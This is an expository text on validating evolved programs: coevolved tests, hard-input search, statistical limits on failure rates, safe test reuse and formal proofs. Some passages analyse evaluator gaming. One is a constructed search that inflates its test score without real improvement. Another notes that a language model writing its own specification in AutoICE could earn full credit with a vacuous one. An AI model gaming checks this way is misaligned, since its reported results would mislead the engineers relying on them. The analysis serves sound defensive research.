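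Later researchers found several ways for the method to fail. One is cycling, where tests might drift towards short batches of transactions, so schedulers improve on those and get worse on long ones, after which the tests drift back. Both populations keep changing without improving overall. The other main problem is disengagement, or loss of pressure, where one side becomes so strong that all its opponents get the same score and selection has no basis for choosing among them. According to *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), this is more likely when the problem favours one side. Tests often have that advantage, since it is easier to invent an impossible task than to solve a hard one. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) adds overspecialisation, where a program learns to beat only some of its opponents, and forgetting, where it loses an ability it once had.

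Casas describes two remedies by Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew. The first makes each test worth a fixed amount, which the programs that pass it share. If $n_k$ programs pass test *k*, a program's score is

$$\sum_{k\ \text{passed}} \frac{1}{n_k}$$

Each test is worth one point, divided equally among the programs that pass it, so a program earns 0.1 for a test that ten programs pass and the full point for a test that only it passes. This protects a program with a rare ability even if it does poorly on other tests.

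The second remedy is a hall of fame, an archive of the best test from every generation, which new programs also have to face. This counters cycling and forgetting. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who evolved robots to chase each other, pointed out that old opponents gradually outnumber current ones, so programs adapt more and more to the past. This is much less of a drawback for software than for competing robots, because an old bug should stay fixed. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) uses a language model to evolve small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer, and each new program must defeat all its predecessors. Over many rounds, the programs became more general, as measured against human-written opponents that the search hadn't used.

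Restoring lost selection pressure is harder. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) mentions an attempt to reward opponents that produced widely varying scores. The attempt failed because those opponents were rarely hard to beat.

### Keeping evolved tests valid

A test rewarded for making programs fail may evolve into one that no program could pass. *ACE* (2026), in which one language model both writes programs and attacks them, discards every test that all the candidates fail, on the grounds that such tests are usually invalid. This is practical, but like differential testing, it misses real bugs that every candidate shares.

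Oj, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Loops*, use a stronger reference. They evolve methods for making language models cheaper to run, such as compressing the cache of intermediate results. A test *b* counts only if the uncompressed model does well on it and the compressed model does much worse:

$$E(\text{full}, b) > \tau_0 \quad \text{and} \quad E(\text{full}, b) - E(\text{compressed}, b) > \tau$$

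Here *E* is the expected score, $\tau_0$ is the minimum for the uncompressed model and $\tau$ is the required gap. The search evolves a short program that writes the tests. A failure is easier to understand from such a program than from a single text of many thousands of words. One program put a current ledger in the middle of a long text and an old one, clearly labelled as outdated, at the end. On questions about the current ledger, the uncompressed model scored 0.93 and the compressed model scored 0.35.

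In a full experiment, Oj and colleagues alternated between evolving tests and evolving the compression method. The first round of tests hid one ledger entry among many similar ones, and the original method scored 0.25. The improved method, which reserved space for every part of the text, scored 0.85. On a second round of tests, the improved method scored only 0.25, while the original scored 0.45. This is partly because the search had chosen these tests to defeat the improved method, but it also means that a repair can make a program worse elsewhere. The next version scored 0.95 and 1.00 on the two sets of tests. Its average on the established RULER benchmark rose only from 0.750 to 0.758, so most of the improvement was on the kinds of cases the tests had exposed.

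Oj and colleagues suggest measuring robustness by the cost of finding a failure. They broke one compression method for an average of $0.20, and a method that reads only part of the cache for less than a cent. This measure is useful for comparing programs tested in the same way, but it gives only an upper limit, because a better tester might find a failure for less. In their experiments, small models found failures for a fraction of the cost of larger ones.

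### Why harder tests may not be enough

Finding hard inputs helps only if they affect which program is selected. *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) searched for them while evolving bin-packing rules. Every five generations, it looked for the mix of item sizes, within a set distance of the training data, on which the current best rule performed worst, and added that mix to the cases used to score rules.

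Liu and colleagues tested the resulting rules on five unfamiliar distributions of item sizes. Rules from an ordinary search called EoH used 4.8% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 1.9% for the old best-fit rule. Adding the hard cases lowered the figure to 1.7% at one of the four permitted distances they tried. The other three gave 1.9%, 2.0% and 2.9%, so only one setting clearly beat best fit.

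They ranked rules by their average score over all the cases, because ranking by the worst case let single outliers dominate the search. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues show the drawback of averaging with evolved rules for admitting requests to a GPU with limited room. Each rule must accept or reject a request without knowing how many will follow. The baseline accepts requests in order of arrival. They ran five searches with each of several scoring methods and tested the winning rules on later days of real traffic.

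| Score used by the search | Average gain | Request streams worse than baseline | Average over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Average difference, hard inputs added | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% worse |
| RAISE | 35.5% | 7.4% | 8.6% worse |
| Average of the worst 5% of differences | 12.3% | Under 0.01% | 6.0% better |

The rules with high averages rejected low-value requests in the hope of better ones. This worked on long streams, but on short ones the better requests never came and the GPU stayed partly empty. Adding hard inputs didn't change that, because gains on long streams still outweighed losses on short ones.

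The last row uses a different score. For each stream, the evaluator subtracts the baseline's cost from the new rule's cost, then averages the worst 5% of these differences. If that average is below zero, the overall average must be too, because the other 95% are at least as good. The rules evolved with this score stopped rejecting requests after a while. They lost more than half of the average gain but did worse than the baseline on almost no streams.

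Harder inputs helped Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues evolve traffic-routing programs whose worst-case performance was about 28 times better than that of FunSearch's programs. But the researchers also explained to the language model why each input caused trouble and evolved separate programs for different kinds of traffic, so the inputs alone don't account for the improvement.

A score for the worst 5% of streams is an average, so it can hide a single large failure. With 10,000 streams, it covers 500. If a program beats the baseline by 6 points on 499 of them and does 2,000 points worse on the other, it still averages about 2 points better than the baseline. When that one failure would be catastrophic, the input that causes it should become a pass-or-fail test.

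## What a clean test record proves about rare failures

A search for hard inputs can show that an evolved program fails, but not how often it would fail in use. Estimating that rate requires tests drawn at random from real use. If the program passes them all, engineers can calculate an upper limit on its failure rate, though the limit is often higher than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a finished program fails on a fraction *p* of the cases it meets in real use. An engineer draws *n* of those cases independently and runs the program on each. The chance that it passes them all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

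$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A program that fails more than about once in 1,000 runs would pass 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time, so 3,000 clean tests rule out higher failure rates with 95% confidence. This doesn't mean the program has a 95% chance of being that safe, because that chance also depends on how likely it was to be safe before anyone tested it. For the clean-up routine described earlier, which must not destroy records more than once in 100 million runs, reaching the same confidence takes 300 million clean runs.

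One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. Engineers usually then fix the fault, which produces a different program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can add a worse fault than it removes, so the repaired program needs its own long clean record. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also counts test evidence only for the software version that produced it. A parent program's clean record therefore doesn't apply to the program evolved from it, even if the edit changed only five characters.

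### A billion hours

For a program that runs continuously, hours replace tests in the formula. A common target for critical equipment in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, by Littlewood and Strigini's figures, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But demonstrating that a program meets the target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is 342,000 years for one copy of the program, or 34 years for 10,000 copies.

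Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met that target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. They then considered several ways to shorten the test.

Reliability-growth models fit a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers remove its bugs, then extend the curve. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the failure rate was 0.98 per input at the first bug and 0.0008 at the sixth. On the fitted curve, the program would reach the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but at ten inputs a second the 23rd would take 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system, where total testing time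 grew nearly twelvefold while the mean time between failures grew less than fourfold.

Testing faster than real time works better for some programs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at the target rate is over a million years for a flight controller with ten inputs a second, 1.3 years for a program with one input a day, and 16 days for a program with one input a month. Butler and Finelli excluded such slow systems because they were writing about real-time control, but a program that plans the next day's warehouse routes may need only one input a day. Engineers can also divide the tests among many machines.

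The third idea is to run three separately written programs and take a majority vote. If each fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, at least two will fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. However, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for every programmer. Candidates from one evolutionary search are probably even less independent, since they share ancestors, a language model and an evaluator.

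Butler and Finelli conclude that testing alone cannot establish failure rates this low. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that even IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard that highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, accepts that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### How much prior evidence helps

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what an assessor believed beforehand. If the assessor starts with almost no information and the program runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is

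$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. For the same test record to give even odds on the million hours, the assessor must have believed the odds were close to even before testing. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the prior probability of lasting that long had to be 46%.

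Past success with the same development method adds only limited assurance about the next product. If all *n* previous products met their goal and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will meet its goal is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 92% after ten successes out of ten.

Later researchers tried to use prior evidence without overstating it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains the danger: when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior beliefs, including any that the assessor made up to complete the calculation. Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for the beliefs that the assessor can justify, then assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor has confidence *θ* that a program contains no faults at all. In the worst case, a faulty program's failure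 rate is only just above the permitted limit *b*, where tests are least likely to expose it. After *n* clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the program meets the limit is

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

If we start out 75% confident that a program meets the billion-hour target, reaching 95% confidence takes 1.85 billion failure-free hours instead of 3 billion. Starting from 90% confidence takes 750 million. A more realistic 10,000 failure-free hours raises 75% confidence only to 75.0002%. Prior confidence is more useful for modest targets. For a limit of one failure in 10,000 runs, starting from 75% confidence cuts the requirement from 30,000 tests to about 18,500, which take about half an hour at ten tests a second.

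Researchers disagree somewhat about how pessimistic to be. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They add that simulation has made long tests feasible, but that the main doubt then becomes whether the test software and the oracle are right, since even a million clean runs are weak evidence if the oracle can't recognise a failure.

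Another response is to claim reliability over a shorter period. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stage of a release needs evidence only about the short period ahead. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99% chance of running for ten more, and those ten hours then count as evidence for the next claim.

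### Choosing the best of many candidates

The rule of three assumes that the engineer picked the program before running the tests, but an evolutionary search picks the program because it passed them.

Suppose a search leaves 1,000 candidates, and each fails on average once in 1,000 runs. An engineer runs every candidate on 3,000 tests and keeps one that passes them all. About 50 candidates will pass them all by luck, so the chosen candidate's clean record is no evidence that it is safer than the rest.

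To correct for this, the engineer divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the candidates. With *m* candidates and a failure rate of *p* to rule out, the number of tests is

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(m/0.05)}{p}$$

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a single program needs about 3,000 clean tests, the best of 1,000 programs needs about 9,900, and the best of a million needs about 16,800. The number grows slowly because each additional test makes every bad candidate less likely to have a clean record by luck.

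Running 9,900 tests on each of 1,000 candidates takes nearly 10 million runs. Choosing the winner with one set of tests and then running only that program on 3,000 new ones takes far fewer. If the winner fails and the engineer tries the runner-up on the same new tests, the requirement rises to about 3,700 because there are now two candidates.

### Tests that the search has already used

This correction no longer works once the search uses the test results to write new candidates. Those candidates then depend partly on which test cases happened to be drawn. Counting the scored candidates isn't enough, because different results would have led to different candidates.

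Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, found that it is enough to count the possible replies. If everything that the search learns from the tests fits into *k* bits, there are at most $2^k$ different things that it could have learned. Gallego applies this argument to evolutionary search, using the following quantities:

- *N* is the number of test cases, drawn independently from the distribution of real cases.
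- *B* is the range of the score on one case, meaning the highest possible score minus the lowest.
- *k* is the total feedback in bits. A round with two possible replies adds one bit, and a round with *F* possible replies adds $\log_2 F$.
- *β* is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong.
- *r* is the safety margin to subtract from a measured score.

The theorem sets

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

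With probability at least 1 − *β*, every candidate in the run has a true average score no lower than its measured average minus *r*. This holds however the search generates candidates, even if they exploit the tests.

The proof has three steps:

1. Draw a tree with a branch for every possible reply in every round. Each point in the tree corresponds to one candidate, which the search would write after that exact sequence of replies. If the search makes random choices, fix those first. The tree, with the starting program included, then contains at most $2^{k+1}$ candidates, all determined before anyone draws the tests.
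2. For any one of these candidates, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers, limits the chance that the measured average exceeds the true one by more than *r* to $e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$.
3. Require this chance to be at most $\beta/2^{k+1}$, so that the chances for all the candidates add up to no more than *β*. Solving for *r* gives the formula.

In Gallego's experiment with GPU kernels, a short run had ten rounds and three scored settings. Even if the search had learned only whether each new kernel beat the current one, *k* would be 10. With *β* = 0.05,

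$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{11 \ln 2 + \ln 20}{6}} \approx 1.33\,B$$

The margin is wider than the whole range of scores, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Reducing the margin to 0.1*B* would take about 530 settings, compared with about 150 for a single program that had never used the tests. The real search also received exact speeds for each setting, about 1,920 bits over ten rounds, which raises the requirement to about 67,000 settings. The three settings also weren't random draws, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

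The same tree gives a rule for clean records. To rule out failure rates above *p*, the program needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{p}$$

clean tests. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that comes to about 10,600 tests after ten rounds with one bit each, and 4.2 million after 6,000 rounds. The fresh 3,000 tests are a bargain by comparison.

### How a search can inflate its score

A better proof couldn't shrink the margin by much, because Gallego also constructs a search that inflates its score at nearly the rate the theorem allows. This search needs programs that can sort test cases into *m* equally common groups and do better or worse by an amount *σ* on any of those groups. A kernel that reads the input size at run time can do this easily.

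A random draw of *N* test cases puts more cases in some groups than in others. For each pair of groups, the search tries a program that does better than a reference program on the first group and worse on the second, and checks only which program scored higher. This shows which group has more test cases. After *m*/2 comparisons, the search builds a final program that, in each pair, does better than the reference on the group with more test cases and worse on the other.

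In real use, the gains and losses cancel exactly. On the tests, if *m* is at most *N*/4, the final program beats the reference on average by at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}$$

With 48 tests, 12 groups and the largest possible *σ*, this guarantees 3 points on a scale of 100. In Gallego's simulation, six yes-or-no answers produced a gain of 14 points without any actual improvement.

Both results grow with the square root of *k*/*N*, so they differ only by constant factors. Gallego checked the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, assuming two standard inequalities without proving them.

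This attack fails if programs can't recognise test cases. Suppose the tests use input sizes drawn from 100,000 possibilities. A program with special code for a few specific sizes will rarely be tested on one of them, and Gallego proves that its score can rise only slightly. But a program can also sort sizes into ranges, and in simulation this inflated the score nearly 50 times as much as naming individual sizes. Drawing from a large set of sizes therefore protects only against programs that recognise individual sizes.

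The attack is also a worst case, because it is designed only to inflate the score. Sun, Zeng and colleagues note in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) that reused benchmarks often show less overfitting than the theory allows. Engineers can reasonably expect an error smaller than *r*, but they need fresh tests to measure it.

### Reusing tests safely

The theorem suggests a remedy, which is to give the search less information. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, Thresholdout, is a small program that hides a second set of test cases from the search. The search can use its own training cases freely. When it submits a candidate, Thresholdout compares the candidate's averages on the two sets. If the averages are close, Thresholdout reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns a score with random noise added, so the result depends very little on any single test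 case. The number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the number of answers that reveal overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size.

The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for machine-learning competitions, publishes a new score only when an entry improves significantly on the best so far. This works because a long series of "no improvement" replies contains very little information. For example, a 200-round search might stop after three promotions, where a promotion means that a candidate replaces the current program. If the search learns only whether each round brought a promotion, its tree of possible replies has about 1.3 million points, compared with more than $10^{60}$ for 200 unrestricted yes-or-no replies. For a margin of 0.1*B*, limiting the replies in this way cuts the number of tests from about 7,100 to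 about 860.

Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, also returns only the promotion decision. It divides the permitted chance of error among all the histories that could have led to each comparison. If each round offers *K* candidates, the number of possible histories before round *t* with *p* earlier promotions is

$$\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$$

A candidate needs stronger evidence as this number grows. With probability 95%, or whatever level the user chooses, every promotion in the run is then a real improvement in average performance.

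The experiment used programs that predict types of forest cover. In each run, a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds. A promotion counted as false if accuracy didn't improve on a separate set of 50,000 cases. The table gives totals for 30 runs at each size of test set, with the average final gain in percentage points.

| Promotion rule | False promotions, 2,000 tests | Gain | False promotions, 10,000 tests | Gain |
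|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the round's candidates | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Population search inspired by AlphaEvolve | 89 | 6.72 | 59 | 6.85 |
| Error divided equally among all comparisons | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 tests, about a fifth of the AlphaEvolve-style search's promotions were wrong. Most of these errors can't have mattered much, because taking the best candidate led to the same final gain as REUSE. Dividing the error equally also prevented false promotions, even though it ignores the dependence on earlier results, so the experiment doesn't show that this dependence caused the errors. REUSE probably gained more with 2,000 tests because it accepts weaker evidence in the early rounds, when large improvements are available.

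REUSE made about three promotions per run with 2,000 tests, compared with 13 for the first rule. This difference may matter more for safety, because each promotion is another chance to introduce a rare fault.

These methods make selection harder because FunSearch and AlphaEvolve choose parents by score. A practical compromise is to give the search full scores on one set of tests and decide which programs to promote using a second set that returns only restricted feedback.

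### Changed conditions, dependent tests and large losses

These limits apply only to the conditions that produced the tests. If a scheduler passed 3,000 batches from last year's traffic and customers now send larger ones, the 3/*n* limit may no longer hold. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) criticises the usual practice of either keeping all the old evidence or discarding it, and instead gives it a reduced weight, which someone still has to justify. Passing tests chosen for their difficulty also doesn't yield a failure rate, unless the engineer knows how common each test case would be in real use and corrects for it, as in importance sampling.

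When tests depend on each other, a clean record is weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests. If requests arrive in bursts of 100 that all succeed or all fail, 3,000 clean requests amount to only 30 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Merely suspecting that test results depend on each other can limit how much confidence testing provides. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 70% confident that a nuclear reactor's protection software has no faults. If the assessor also sees a 10% chance that successes tend to follow successes, by their formula no number of clean tests can raise confidence in the software above 87.5%. A faulty program could produce the same endless clean record as a perfect one if its tests were all easy in the same way.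 For software that certainly has some faults, a long enough clean record lowers the assessor's confidence, because easy tests or a broken oracle become the more likely explanation.

A failure rate also leaves out the size of the loss. Gallego's theorem covers only scores with a fixed range, and an evaluator that gives every wrong output a zero treats a garbled log entry and a deleted database alike. To include the loss, engineers can put 3/*n* into the earlier formula for expected damage. If a program runs *M* times a year and each failure costs *c*, keeping the expected damage below *D* a year takes

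$$n \approx \frac{3Mc}{D}$$

clean tests. For the clean-up routine, with a million runs a year, $5 million per failure and a limit of $50,000, that is the same 300 million runs as before. A backup that reduces the cost of each failure to a tenth also reduces the tests to 30 million.

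## Proving evolved code correct

Passing tests can only put an upper limit on how often a program fails. A proof can rule out failure on every permitted input, so nobody has to estimate a failure rate or check which test cases the search has already used. For short programs, a logic solver can often find such a proof without human help. If the program is wrong, the solver returns an input on which it fails, and the search can use that input as a new test.

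### The average of two numbers

Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, used genetic programming in this way. One of their tasks was to average two whole numbers and round down. The search produced two wrong programs and then a correct one. With 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255 and wrap round above that, they behave like this:

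| Program | Example of a failure | Its answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x + y) / 2 | 200 and 100 | 22 | 150 |
| x/2 + y/2 | 3 and 5 | 3 | 4 |
| (x AND y) + ((x XOR y) >> 1) | None exists | | |

The first program fails because 200 + 100 is 300, which wraps around to 44 before the program halves it. The second rounds each half down separately, so its result is 1 too low whenever both numbers are odd.

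The third works on the binary digits. AND keeps the digits that are 1 in both numbers, XOR keeps those that are 1 in only one of them, and `>> 1` shifts everything one place to the right, which halves the number and rounds down. A digit that both numbers share counts twice in their sum, so

$$x + y = 2\,(x \text{ AND } y) + (x \text{ XOR } y)$$

Halving both sides gives the program, and every intermediate result fits in 8 bits. For 200 and 100, the program adds 64 and 86 to get 150.

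To check a candidate, Katz and Peled's system translates it into a formula $\eta_P$ that relates its inputs to its output. It combines this with a precondition $\varphi$, which describes the permitted inputs, and a postcondition $\psi$, which describes a correct output:

$$\varphi \land \eta_P \land \lnot\psi$$

An SMT solver is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. It can check an evolved program using a formula that is true when the input is permitted, the program gives a particular output for that input, and the output is wrong. Any values the solver finds are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the program is correct on every permitted input.

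A computer can try all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers in an instant, so no solver is needed. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of 32-bit numbers, and trying them all would take 585 years at a billion pairs a second. The solver works on the formula instead of trying every pair, and Katz and Peled report that it easily handles even 128-bit numbers.

Random testing would have exposed both wrong programs quickly, since the first fails on about half of all pairs and the second on a quarter. A proof is more valuable when a fault affects only a handful of pairs, because any realistic number of random tests could miss it.

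### Turning counterexamples into tests

The solver's verdict alone gives the search little guidance. Katz and Peled distinguished programs that are correct on no inputs, on some inputs and on all inputs. Both of the wrong averaging programs are correct on some inputs, although one may be much closer to a solution. Katz and Peled therefore saved each counterexample as a test case and included the test results in the score. A new candidate that repeats the overflow then fails on the saved pair, and running the test is much faster than calling the solver.

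This is a form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes as a loop of two phases:

1. A generator looks for a program that meets the specification on every saved input.
2. A verifier looks for any permitted input on which that program breaks the specification. If it finds one, it adds the input to the saved set and the loop repeats. If it proves that there is none, the loop ends with a correct program.

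*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) points out that the loop also works with a verifier that can only find counterexamples, not prove correctness. The verifier could be a fuzzer, but the loop would then end when the fuzzer ran out of time, and the resulting program would be well tested rather than proven correct.

Krawiec, Błądek and Swan call the evolutionary version counterexample-driven genetic programming. David, Kroening and Lewis (2015), in *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis*, measured a system that ran three program generators in parallel. One used genetic programming, another tried every program in order of length, and the third turned the search into a logic problem. The genetic programming generator scored each program by the number of saved inputs it handled correctly. It kept its population from one round to the next, because programs that handled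 the earlier inputs would probably handle most of the new set too.

The system solved 75 of 96 problems within three minutes each. It needed 9 rounds and 10 seconds on average, so a few well-chosen inputs were enough to rule out the wrong programs. Genetic programming returned an answer first in 31% of cases, and David and colleagues found it especially good at producing candidates. But the solutions averaged only six instructions, and the experiment doesn't show how genetic programming would have done alone.

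### Loops and systems of any size

Katz and Peled's averaging programs translate directly into a formula because they contain no loops. For programs that run continuously, they used a model checker, which examines every state that a finite system can reach. One task was to write rules for two processes sharing a resource, so that they never use it at the same time and neither waits forever. A program earned credit for letting processes make progress only once it had ruled out simultaneous use. The search found two correct algorithms that are arguably simpler than Peterson's, the standard textbook solution.

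These results hold for exactly two processes. No general method can decide whether such a program is correct for every number of processes, so Katz and Peled checked larger systems at many specific sizes and saved the configurations that caused failures. They found an error this way in α-core, a published protocol for coordinating processes, and evolved a one-line correction. They accept a program once it has passed enough checks, which is strong evidence that it is correct but not a proof for every configuration.

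### Checking an evolved program against its baseline

Engineers often want an evolved program to give exactly the same output as its baseline, only faster. They can then use the baseline *P* as the specification and ask a solver for any permitted input *x* on which the evolved program *P′* differs:

$$\exists x:\ P(x) \neq P'(x)$$

If no input makes the evolved program and the baseline produce different outputs, the two programs are equivalent. Engineers don't have to write a specification to check this, but the evolved program must reproduce any bugs in the baseline to pass.

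An early system that combined random search with equivalence checking was STOKE, from *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012), which looked for faster machine code. It repeatedly makes a random change to a single program and sometimes keeps a change for the worse, to avoid getting stuck. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives the cost that STOKE minimises for a rewrite *R* of a program *T*:

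$$\text{cost}(R, T) = \omega_e \times \text{eq}(R, T) + \omega_p \times \text{perf}(R)$$

*eq* measures how far the outputs differ, *perf* estimates the running time, and the two weights set their relative importance. A symbolic validator can calculate *eq* for all inputs, or test cases can estimate it. Estimating it takes less computation, but the validator must still check the final program. As with any weighted penalty, if $\omega_e$ is too small, a fast incorrect program can score better than a slower correct one.

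For larger programs, engineers still rely mostly on tests and human review. Novikov and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on an arithmetic circuit in its TPU chips, which run AI models. The search removed some unnecessary bits from the circuit's description, and the chip's designers validated the change. Other tools later in the design process independently made the same simplification, which is further evidence that it was safe. The researchers required the change to pass "robust verification methods" but don't say which ones, so it is unclear whether they included an exhaustive proof.

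Novikov and colleagues describe the checks on attention code in more detail. Attention is the calculation a language model uses to relate each token to the others, and AlphaEvolve edited the code that a compiler had produced for it. During the search, the evaluator compared every candidate with the original on random inputs. After the search, human experts confirmed that the final version, which ran the main calculation 32% faster, was correct for all possible inputs. However, Novikov and colleagues don't mention a machine-checked proof, so confidence in that claim depends on the experts having made no mistake.

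*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applied similar checks to code that calculates with encrypted data without decrypting it. For one encryption scheme, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate and compared the decrypted result with the right answer. It also tested every value of the 3-bit lookup tables. The central operation became 2.5 times faster. A programmer reviewed the winning code before merging it because, according to Gorantala and colleagues, automatically checking its equivalence to the original is "currently an unsolved research problem". This is true of large calculations on specialised chips, but solvers can already check short programs such as the averaging example.

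Their biggest single improvement came when the evolved code stopped converting some numbers to 8-bit integers. The conversion was unnecessary because the numbers always lay between 0 and 255, and the 16-bit floating-point format already in use could represent them exactly. That format cannot represent 257, so the shortcut is safe only while an earlier step keeps the numbers in range. A proof of equivalence would have to include that range as a precondition, and someone would have to prove that the earlier step guarantees it.

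### Language models that write proofs

Engineers can have a language model write a proof along with the code, instead of leaving the proof to a solver. The three main languages for this are Dafny, Verus and Lean. In Dafny, the author states preconditions and postconditions, and an SMT solver tries to prove that the code meets them. The author usually has to help by adding loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop. Verus works similarly for Rust programs and also requires proof that machine integers don't overflow. In Lean, the author writes out the steps of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each one.

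Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested nine models on writing a program and proving that it meets a given formal specification. The model usually had five attempts at each task and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
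| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Writing the programs was easy for the models, but proving them correct was hard. These figures are now well out of date, at least for Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks from the same benchmark when it could make 50 calls and search Lean's mathematical library. Part of the increase from 27% comes from using a subset of the tasks, but most of it probably comes from the longer process, because newer models from the leading US companies did about as well as older ones with the original method.

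The method also affected results on *AlgoVeri* (2026), which states the same classical algorithms as tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of the 77 tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean, while a system built for Lean proofs solved 62.3%. Low scores in one language may therefore reflect how researchers used the model more than what can be proved in that language.

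An evolved program is already written, so the model only has to add the proof. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 finished programs without their proof annotations, Bursuc and colleagues found that the best score by a single model had risen from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, raised the score of the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 by 16 percentage points, to 86%. Their system rejects any attempt that changes the program's logic. This check is essential for evolved code, because a model that rewrites a program to make it easier to prove may also undo the improvement the search found.

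It is uncertain how well this works on evolved code. Solutions to the vericoding tasks are usually under 100 lines, and success fell as solutions grew longer. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, can evolve hundreds of lines. Most evolved programs also lack a formal specification, so an engineer would have to write one first.

### Searches that use a proof checker as the evaluator

A few evolutionary systems score candidates with a proof checker. *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) evolves C programs from requests in ordinary language. A language model writes the code and adds a formal specification in comments. A candidate earns one point if the verification tool Frama-C accepts its form and another if Frama-C's proof component can prove that the code meets the specification. The search starts with five candidates and runs for up to five generations, stopping when a candidate earns both points.

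In the best case, evolutionary search produced a proof for 90.36% of tasks, compared with 85.36% when a model repeatedly repaired a single program using about the same number of calls. The choice of model mattered far more than the evolution. With the small Llama 3.1 8B, the search proved only 7.5% of the tasks in the larger of the two main task sets.

The score has a serious flaw. The model writes both the code and the specification, so it could earn both points with a specification that every program meets. The prompts include an instruction to stay consistent with the user's request, but neither the score nor the reported success rate measures whether the model does. The 90.36% is therefore the share of programs that match their own specifications, and the share that do what the user asked could be lower.

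Even with a sound checker, the search needs a way to rank valid candidates. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) includes a run of ShinkaEvolve that aimed to improve a proven bound in complex analysis, using a Lean-based evaluator. Of 103 programs, 15 failed, 88 certified the starting value, and none improved on it. Most changes were cosmetic. This was a single run, but almost every valid candidate had the same score, so selection had almost no basis for choosing between them.

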